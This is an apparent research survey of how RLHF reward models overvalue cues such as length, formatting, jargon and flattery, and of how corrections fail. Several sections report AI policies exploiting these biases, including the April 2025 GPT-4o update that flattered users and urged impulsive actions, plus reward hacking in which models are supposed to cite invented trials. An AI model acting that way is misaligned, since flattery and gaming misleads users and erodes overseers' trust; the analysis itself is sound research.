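To find out whether a reward model uses a cue, researchers change the cue, hold the content fixed and compare the scores. *SteerRM* (2026) writes this *counterfactual test* for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists:

```
format effect = r(x, answer in Markdown) − r(x, same answer in plain text)
```

If the short answer about colds scores 1.5 in plain text and 1.9 with a heading and bullet points, the formatting adds 0.4 points. The effect of formatting is easy to isolate because a program can remove it without changing the words. Removing jargon or flattery requires rewriting the answer, and a language model that does this may also change the answer's grammar, length or facts.

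Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting each answer twice. GPT-4o first added jargon to the answer, then rewrote the result in plain language. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any changes GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites text should affect both about equally.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed reasons why a reward model scored two answers differently. The researchers added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passed only if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. When GPT-4o proposed reasons for the scores of three reward models, between 35% and 38% of them passed. Smaller models that the researchers trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. The rewrites may have caused some of the failures, but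 the low pass rates are still a reason to test plausible explanations of a score before accepting them.

### Where people and reward models part ways

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five cues: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues count an answer as vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They prepared 100 pairs of rewritten answers for each cue and had three people judge every pair. Four reward models, all trained on the data skewed towards lists, scored the same pairs.

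| Cue | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The reward models reproduced people's preference on lists. Their results for sycophancy were also close to people's, though the researchers had asked GPT-4o for mild agreement and told it not to be "over the top". People usually preferred the shorter and plainer answer, but the reward models chose the longer one more than half the time and the one with jargon more than twice as often as people did.

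The figures for jargon suggest how this happens. In the training data, labellers chose the answer with more jargon slightly more than half the time, but when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with more jargon only a fifth of the time. Perhaps the technical answers in the training data were also better informed, and the reward models learned to reward the vocabulary along with the knowledge. But the two groups judged answers to different questions, and GPT-4o's jargon could be extreme. In one example, GPT-4o replaced "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

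Across the five cues, having more of a cue correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The paper describes the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The change of sign matters more than the ratio, because people on average slightly disfavoured the cues that the models favoured.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. This figure is less informative, because people's verdicts on single pairs were unreliable. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The overall rates in the table are more reliable, because even if single verdicts were noisy, people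 chose the longer answer clearly less than half the time.

The rewrites also sometimes changed the content. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might find useful. Making an answer vaguer necessarily changes its content, because it replaces specific facts. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, which often required knowledge of their field.

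In the paper, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same pairs and chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices instead of people's could learn a strong preference for flattery that people don't share, by predicting its labellers correctly.

### Hedging, agreement and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat expressed uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and a direct wrong answer last. Under this ranking, a hedge should never put a correct answer below a wrong one.

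All five models broke this rule. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over an unhedged wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The main text gives this as "22.6%", but the detailed results show that it is a difference in points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the older model to 30.6 for the smallest recent one. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer over the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

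The models mostly penalised hedges on wrong answers as well. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer to a maths question higher with the hedge than without it in 0.7% of cases. One exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions. The experiment used a single hedging phrase and very short answers, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to a qualification in the middle of a long reply. If it does, training against these scores would discourage the policy from expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified.

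To test for sycophancy, the researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. Because every model had started with the right answer, agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly an error.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
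| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The right-hand column serves as a control, because a correct suggestion should do no harm. Yet with correct suggestions, DeBERTa gave the right answer to only 60.2% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Any change to the prompt seems to disrupt this model's answers, so some of its 63.3% may reflect instability rather than deference to the user. The Allen Institute's model gives the clearest evidence of sycophancy, because it almost never went wrong when the user was right but went wrong more than half the time when the user was wrong.

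Reward models may also favour answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. To measure resemblance, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of ten language models would find an answer. They then subtracted what is typical for the other nine, so that an answer all ten find easy to predict doesn't count as resembling any one of them:

```
s(m)           = log-probability of the answer under model m
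                 / length of the answer in bytes
resemblance(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models
```

They compared this measure with the rewards given to 4,800 answers written by 24 models. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This is weaker evidence than the counterfactual tests, because nobody rewrote the same answer in two styles. If one model tends to write better answers, resemblance to it will correlate with higher rewards even if the reward model ignores style.

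### How a small bonus becomes a common habit

These tests measure what a reward model prefers. How far the preference reaches the policy depends on how hard training pushes. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so a cue that adds a fixed bonus changes its own odds by

```
odds after training = odds before training × exp(bonus / β)
```

Bullet points received a bonus of 0.2 in the example with conflicting labels. With β = 0.05, a bonus of that size multiplies a cue's odds by exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55. If the cue appears in 2% of the reference policy's answers, training raises its odds from 0.0204 to 1.11, so it then appears in about 53% of answers.

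| β | Odds multiply by | Share of answers with the cue (2% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.8% |

The calculation assumes that all else scores equally: apart from the bonus, answers with the cue have the same spread of scores as answers without it. If answers with the cue were otherwise 0.3 points worse, they would trail by 0.1, and at β = 0.05 their share would fall from 2% to 0.3%. Shapira and colleagues give a condition that doesn't need the assumption. In the notation used here, it amounts to

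```
odds after       average of exp(r/β) over reference answers with the cue
-----------  =  ----------------------------------------------------------
odds before      average of exp(r/β) over reference answers without it
```

The exponential gives great weight to the highest-scoring answers in each group. Suppose every answer with the cue scores 0.2, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 0.4. At β = 0.05, that 1% reduces the 55-fold increase to a 1.8-fold one, and the cue ends up in only 3.5% of answers. Rare high-scoring answers that have the cue can instead make the increase larger. The average bonus is therefore a good guide to how common the cue becomes under weak optimisation, but it can mislead under strong optimisation. Both formulas describe the optimal policy, which real training may not reach.

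Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so if all else is equal, an answer with the cue wins whenever the sample contains one, however small the cue's bonus. If 2% of answers have the cue, at least one appears 28% of the time with 16 samples and 73% of the time with 64. Neither method can amplify a cue that the reference policy never produces.

To see whether this predicts real behaviour, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling from a separate model selected sycophantic answers more often as n grew, while on the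 rest it selected them less often. The same reward model can make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, so an average over all questions could hide the increase in sycophancy.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes one case in unusual detail. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and their use rose further with GPT-5.4. The company traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

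OpenAI then compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited data sets. The instructions asked only for playfulness, but mentioning a goblin is an easy way to seem playful, much as adding a heading is an easy way to make an answer seem well organised.

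The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply. During training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, in which a policy rewarded for a habit in one setting can carry it into others. It also describes a loop in which developers reuse the policy's answers as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

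Reuse of this kind raises the starting point for the next round. In the worked example, the first round raised the share of answers containing the cue from 2% to 53%. A second round with the same bonus and β would raise it to 98%. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the company added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

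OpenAI's account lacks evidence for several links in this chain. It doesn't give the size of the bonus, so outsiders can't check whether it was large enough to explain the increase. It also doesn't give the number of data sets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour, which would be unlikely by chance for a single reward chosen in advance. But the audit covered other reward signals too, and this one attracted attention because it stood out. OpenAI did not report the direct test, which would have been to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward. It removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so it is hard to tell from later models how much each contributed. The parallel growth in mentions of creatures with and without the Nerdy instructions is consistent with transfer, but also with some other part of training having encouraged such mentions everywhere.

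### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more serious cue, sycophancy, reached hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

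The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

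A change in weights can reverse the direction of training even if each reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the user-feedback reward adds 0.5:

```
90% main, 10% feedback:   0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5  =  −0.22
50% main, 50% feedback:   0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.5  =  +0.10
```

Training with the first mixture discourages flattery, while training with the second encourages it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights or the size of any effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

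The user feedback was probably an accurate record of what people liked at the time, so the judges themselves favoured this cue, and a reward model that predicted their thumbs ratings perfectly would still have encouraged flattery. The judges had also written the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophantic rewards.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up rates, direct comparisons and usage. These users seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained partly on the same kind of approval. It also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

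## Can a presentation cue be removed from the reward?

When a reward model overvalues length or formatting, developers can subtract points for it, add training pairs that teach the model to ignore it, or edit the model's internal calculations. Each method can weaken the link between the cue and the score. But cues overlap with substance and with one another, so a correction may also discard useful information, go so far that the cue lowers the score, or push the policy towards a different cue.

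### Subtracting points for length

The simplest correction charges each answer for its length:

```
corrected score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)
```

Suppose the short correct answer about colds has 40 tokens and scores 1.5, while the long wrong one has 400 tokens and scores 2.5, including 2 points of undeserved credit for length and headings. A length penalty of λ = 0.5 per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 1.3 and 0.5, so the correct answer now scores higher. But a 400-token answer that needed every word would also lose 2 points.

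Instead of guessing λ, developers can fit a curve to a large set of answers that predicts score from length, then subtract the predicted score from each answer's actual score. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method of this kind. The result depends on which answers go into the fit. Suppose history questions tend to get long answers with high scores and arithmetic questions get short answers with low scores, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question. The fitted curve still rises with length, so subtracting it penalises the longer answers to every question.

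*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method on five reward models with best-of-n sampling and found this kind of problem. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and within those comparisons all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. The quality of the selected AlpacaEval answers fell for two reward models and rose for two, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one.

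### Training on ties

Developers can teach a reward model to ignore a presentation cue by adding tied pairs to its training data. Each pair contains two versions of an answer with the same substance but different presentation, and each version is labelled the winner half the time. This works like a 50/50 soft label, so the loss is smallest when both versions score the same. If one version scores 1 point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning, and the tie pushes the scores together with a net strength of 0.5 × 0.73 − 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.23. If the scores are already equal, the tie has no effect.

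Collecting more ordinary comparisons wouldn't separate the effect of headings from the effect of quality. If better answers tend to have more headings in the population that the pairs come from, the same will be true in a sample ten times as large.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are most useful when only a few can be included. Their less compute-intensive method trains a model without ties, then picks the ties whose two options that model scores most differently. They tested it by fine-tuning a language model with 1 billion parameters using DPO, so the scores were DPO's implicit rewards. In one task, the model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also correlated with the better hotel in training. In the other task, the safer of two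 answers was always better and usually contained more of one emoji. They then reversed these correlations in the test data.

| Training data includes | Hotels: accuracy | Emojis: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The advantage shrank as the number of ties used approached the size of the whole pool, since both methods then use nearly the same ties. Because cues are correlated, training on a tie that changes one cue can also increase the model's overall reliance on cues. Moya and colleagues derived a formula for this effect, and in simulations with simple models it correctly predicted the direction for 99.8% of ties.

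These experiments used cues that a program could change without affecting anything relevant, which is not possible with flattery or jargon. The paper leaves open how to construct reliable ties for ordinary preference data.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also changes the data, but without rewriting answers. It pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts and labels the pairs by rule, so an answer to the wrong question loses however polished it looks. The method guarantees that the labels no longer depend on presentation, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the method's causal diagram of how labels arise is correct.

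### Projecting a cue out of the model

A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a cue. They took the average activation for examples with the cue, subtracted the average for matched examples without it, and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activation h of each new answer:

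```
p  =  (mean h with the cue − mean h without it), scaled to length 1
h′ =  h − α (p·h) p
```

The product p·h measures the activation's component in the direction of the cue. With α = 1, the formula removes that component entirely. To correct for several cues at once, the researchers made their directions perpendicular to one another and subtracted each component.

If the model's last step is linear, so that the score is w·h plus a constant, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

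```
new score = old score − α × (p·h) × (w·p)
```

Here w·p is the number of points the model gives per unit of the cue. If an answer has p·h = 2 and the model gives 0.3 points per unit, the correction subtracts 0.6 points. If the model penalises the cue, w·p is negative and the correction adds points. Unlike a fixed penalty on length, the method doesn't require the developer to know in advance whether the model overvalues or undervalues long answers.

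Projection worked for three of the five biases in the study:

| Bias | Effect of projection |
|---|---|
| Length | Narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers |
| Expressed uncertainty | Reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models |
| Order of options | Reduced the effect of order significantly in three of the five models |
| Agreement with the user | Could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with correct ones or incurring other costs |
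| Resemblance to a particular language model's style | Classed as resistant, because style is entangled with content |

Removal may have failed for sycophancy because users are often right, so agreement with the user is useful evidence that an answer is correct. A direction that captures agreement therefore also contains information that the reward model needs. Hedging is easier to isolate because the researchers could add the same phrase to any answer.

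The result also depends on the strength α. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and noted which version each reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between this choice and whether the model could identify the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Allen Institute's model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1. A developer needs questions with known answers to tune α.

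The corrections did little harm to general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the length correction and 69.3% after it. Fein and colleagues describe this as no worse than the baseline, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

### Separating format from content

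A single direction can mix a cue with other information. *SteerRM* (2026) tries to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran 500 pairs of answers through a reward model. The answers in each pair had the same words, but one was in Markdown and the other in plain text. The researchers chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown, set them to zero and converted the result back into an activation. This method didn't require retraining the reward model.

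Average accuracy across six reward models rose by 7.3 points on the hard cases of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy cases, where the better answer also has the better formatting. Some loss on the easy cases is expected, because the models can no longer rely on formatting to get them right. When both answers had the same format, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point.

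However, the method removed only part of the bias. Before the correction, the six models averaged 88% on easy cases and 46% on hard ones. Afterwards they averaged 83% and 54%. If style no longer affected the scores, the two figures should be about equal, but 70% of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from other features of style, such as length.

The paper also compares its method with simply subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. Subtraction raised Skywork's accuracy to 81.5% on hard cases but cut it to 20.8% on easy ones, so the model now strongly favoured plain text. The researchers attribute this to the mixing of format and content in the activations. But they subtracted the same amount from every answer, at several layers, whether or not the answer had formatting. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only the component that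 is present, just before the score is computed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that every method based on a single direction fails.

Features chosen for one reward model can also be wrong for another. Applying Skywork's ten features to a model called Tulu raised accuracy on hard cases from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on easy cases from 91.9% to 54.2%, and the overall average fell by 6.5 points. Using features chosen for Tulu itself raised the average by 1.6 points.

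### Overcorrection

A correction can also replace a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. Fein and colleagues tested for this on GSM8K, because a solution to a maths problem can be made longer without becoming wrong. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked the same model to make the correct solution more verbose, which raised its average length to 477 words.

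A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. DeBERTa, the older model, performed at chance with the concise solution but did much better with the verbose one. It improved because it rewarded length and the correct solution was now the longer of the two, not because it was better at maths.

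Several newer models had the opposite problem. They chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above it. A reward model can reasonably prefer a concise correct solution to a padded one, but it should score both above a wrong one. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

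Projection narrowed the gap in both directions, as the formula for the score would suggest. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of questions, it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised verbose maths solutions, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers regard this rise as the intended effect. But the model already tended to score long answers higher on RewardBench 2, even though it undervalued them on maths, so a direction found on maths problems may push its other scores the wrong way.

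### When the policy turns to another cue

Even a correction of the right size may not solve the problem. If padding no longer raises the score, the policy can still raise it with other cues that the reward model rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, where correcting for one feature shifts optimisation pressure onto other features correlated with it.

They showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, for 600 steps with GRPO. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus the length penalty given earlier, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each value of λ, and the averages changed as follows.

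| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | no change | no change |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed the problem.

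Hedging takes up space, which may explain the rise in confidence. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" is about a dozen tokens long and would lower the reward by nearly 1 point at λ = 8. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping the phrase reduces the penalty and tends to raise the original score. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty could increase it. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

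The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15. The penalty may also have removed words that helped the model reach the right answer, which would be ordinary overcorrection. The size of the penalty was fixed in advance, not matched to how much the reward model favoured length, and this reward model already gave verbose solutions lower scores on GSM8K, so a milder penalty might have done less damage.

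### Telling the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies that training would produce with and without it. They check whether the correction raises or lowers the true reward, and whether it changes the average of any other *spurious* feature. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the other features are known.

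| | True reward rises | True reward stays the same | True reward falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other spurious features don't change** | Successful correction | No effect | Overcorrection |
| **Another spurious feature changes** | Contaminated success | Neutral substitution | Harmful substitution |

A contaminated success improves answers overall but also changes another cue. Changes in either direction count, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would not be a clean success. The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction, which the paper treats separately as sensitivity to the audit distribution.

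The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which developers test a reward model. The paper's main theorem is that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the developers know the true reward of every answer.

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose that three features describe every answer: length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness alone, but the reward model gives one point per unit of each. The correction removes the point for length. If the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in the reference policy, removing this point changes the optimal policy's average for another feature by

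```
change = − (correlation of that feature with length in the reference policy) / β
```

With β = 4, four reference policies then give four different outcomes.

| In the reference policy, longer answers are | Confidence changes by | Correctness changes by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less correct (correlation −0.4) | 0 | +0.1 | Successful correction |
| less correct (−0.4) and less confident (−0.4) | +0.1 | +0.1 | Contaminated success |
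| more correct (+0.4) and less confident (−0.4) | +0.1 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| more correct (+0.4) | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. The rows differ in how length, confidence and correctness correlate in the policy's own writing, and a fixed set of answers from other sources contains no information about that.

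The theorem shows only that such cases exist. They may be rare, and benchmarks may still be informative. The theorem also assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the reference policy, as they usually do. If they came from the reference policy, testers could in principle predict the optimal policy by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), though a few high-scoring answers might dominate the estimate.

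Tests that only check rankings can also miss changes in the spread of the scores, which corrections often cause. A corrected reward model can rank every test pair as before and still train a different policy. For example, doubling every score leaves all the rankings the same but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

### What testing the policy adds

A second theorem shows that testers can always tell the four outcomes apart if they also have answers from the policies trained with and without the correction, and know the true reward and spurious features of each answer. This follows because the outcomes are defined by changes in the average true reward and average spurious features, which testers can then measure directly. In practice, the theorem helps by specifying what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n sampling or a short training run from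 at least two reference policies of different origins, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside a measure of correctness.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The list of features is known.** Testers have to decide in advance which features to measure and which of them are spurious. If the policy turns to a cue that isn't on the list, the test will miss it. The paper accepts that a good result means only "no substitution within the measured panel".
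- **Each feature can vary while the others stay the same.** This is only roughly true of text. A very short answer has no room for ten exclamation marks, for example.
- **Averages capture the change.** If half the answers became more flattering and half became less so, the average might not move.
- **The true reward can be measured.** In their own experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on TriviaQA as a substitute.

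The division into spurious and relevant features is also too simple for length. Length counts as relevant under the definition because a longer answer can be better by covering more. If a correction for flattery made answers longer, this would therefore not count as a substitution, even if most of the extra words were padding.

### What the published corrections have achieved

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to certify a successful correction. The corrections may have worked, but the papers left out a measurement needed to show it. In 12 of them, researchers tested the policy's own answers and found that quality improved, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. Their results therefore fit either a clean success or one contaminated by changes in those features.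 Lamparth and colleagues add that harmful substitution also remains possible, presumably because the reported measure of quality could have missed a loss. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were.

Five papers showed quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' re-test. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's answers. Judging a correction by the reward model's test scores alone is risky. The length calibration, for example, nearly eliminated the correlation it targeted, yet some of the answers selected with it were worse.

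Removing a cue imperfectly can still improve the reward, and for many purposes that is enough. Projection has some of the better evidence, because Fein and colleagues tested it on answers selected by best-of-64 sampling. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted quality of the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models. For this test, they estimated the length direction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from maths problems. On GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

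These gains are small, and best-of-64 sampling applies less optimization pressure than a long training run. The results also don't show whether the selected answers became more confident or more flattering. Still, for any of those four reward models, a developer would have good reason to choose the corrected version over the uncorrected one.

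## Why does a fixed reward model become less reliable as the policy changes?

Developers usually train a reward model once and then use it to score a policy that keeps changing. The reward model's parameters stay the same, so any given answer gets the same score at the end of training as at the start. But the policy gradually writes different answers, and the reward model may judge these less accurately. Two averages capture the difference:

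```
training error  =  average of (proxy reward − true reward)²
                   over the answers the reward model learned from

error in use    =  average of (proxy reward − true reward)²
                   over the current policy's answers
```

A reward model becomes stale when the policy starts writing more of the kinds of answers that the model misjudges, so the model's error grows even though its parameters haven't changed. (This error is the difference between the model's reward and the true reward. Both must use the same zero point for each prompt, because comparisons don't set one.) A test on held-out comparisons estimates only the error on answers like those in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, concludes that accuracy on such a test can't by itself guarantee good results from policy training.

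Staleness is easy to confuse with selection on ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero. The answer with the highest proxy score then tends to be one with lucky noise. Gao and colleagues work out the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution:

```
expected true score = average + (proxy score − average)
                                × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))
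```

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. This happens even when best-of-2 sampling chooses between two familiar answers and the reward model is as accurate on the winner's kind of answer as on any other. Under this formula, the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise can make the gains from training smaller than the gains in proxy score but can't make the true reward fall. The formula doesn't hold for noise with rare, very large values.

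People can also change their standards. If a health service revises its advice on when to see a doctor about a cold, the true reward of existing answers changes, and the reward model misranks pairs it used to rank correctly. New labels on the old pairs would reveal this. If only the policy had changed, the reward model would still predict new labels on those pairs as well as before.

### When a rare error becomes common

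Suppose a reward model gives 2 undeserved points to answers that cite an invented clinical trial and scores all other answers exactly. If such answers make up 1% of its training data, its mean squared error on that data is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. In a test on 500 pairs of answers drawn from similar data, only about ten pairs would include an invented trial, so the reward model would rank at least 98% of the pairs correctly.

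Training then rewards the policy for inventing trials. Once 60% of its answers invent them, the mean squared error is 0.6 × 2² = 2.4, which is 60 times as large as before, although no answer's score has changed.

It doesn't take much optimisation to get there. Suppose the training data came from the reference policy and answers with and without invented trials are otherwise equally good. At β = 0.4, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an invented trial by exp(2/0.4), about 148, which raises their share from 1% to 60%. The KL divergence is

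```
0.6 × log(0.6/0.01)  +  0.4 × log(0.4/0.99)  =  2.09 nats
```

By the usual formula, best-of-21 sampling has the same KL divergence. But it would choose an invented trial at most 19% of the time, because only 19% of sets of 21 responses contain one. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how often they exploit a particular error.

### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much the error can grow. It uses the chi-squared divergence (χ²), another measure of the distance between two distributions:

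```
average |error| under the policy  ≤  √(1 + χ²) × √(training error)

1 + χ²  =  average over training answers of
           (probability under the policy / probability in training)²
```

Their result bounds the gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward, but the same proof, which uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, also bounds the average size of the error. In the example, 1 + χ² is 0.6²/0.01 + 0.4²/0.99 = 36.2, and its square root is 6.0. Multiplying this by 0.2, the square root of the training error, gives a bound of 1.2. The actual average error is also 1.2 (0.6 × 2).

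The bound is close to the average error here because the policy moved to exactly the answers that the reward model misjudges. If the policy had moved to an equally rare kind of answer that the reward model scores correctly, the bound would still be 1.2 but the average error would be almost zero. The bound gives the worst case for a given shift and doesn't predict what training will do.

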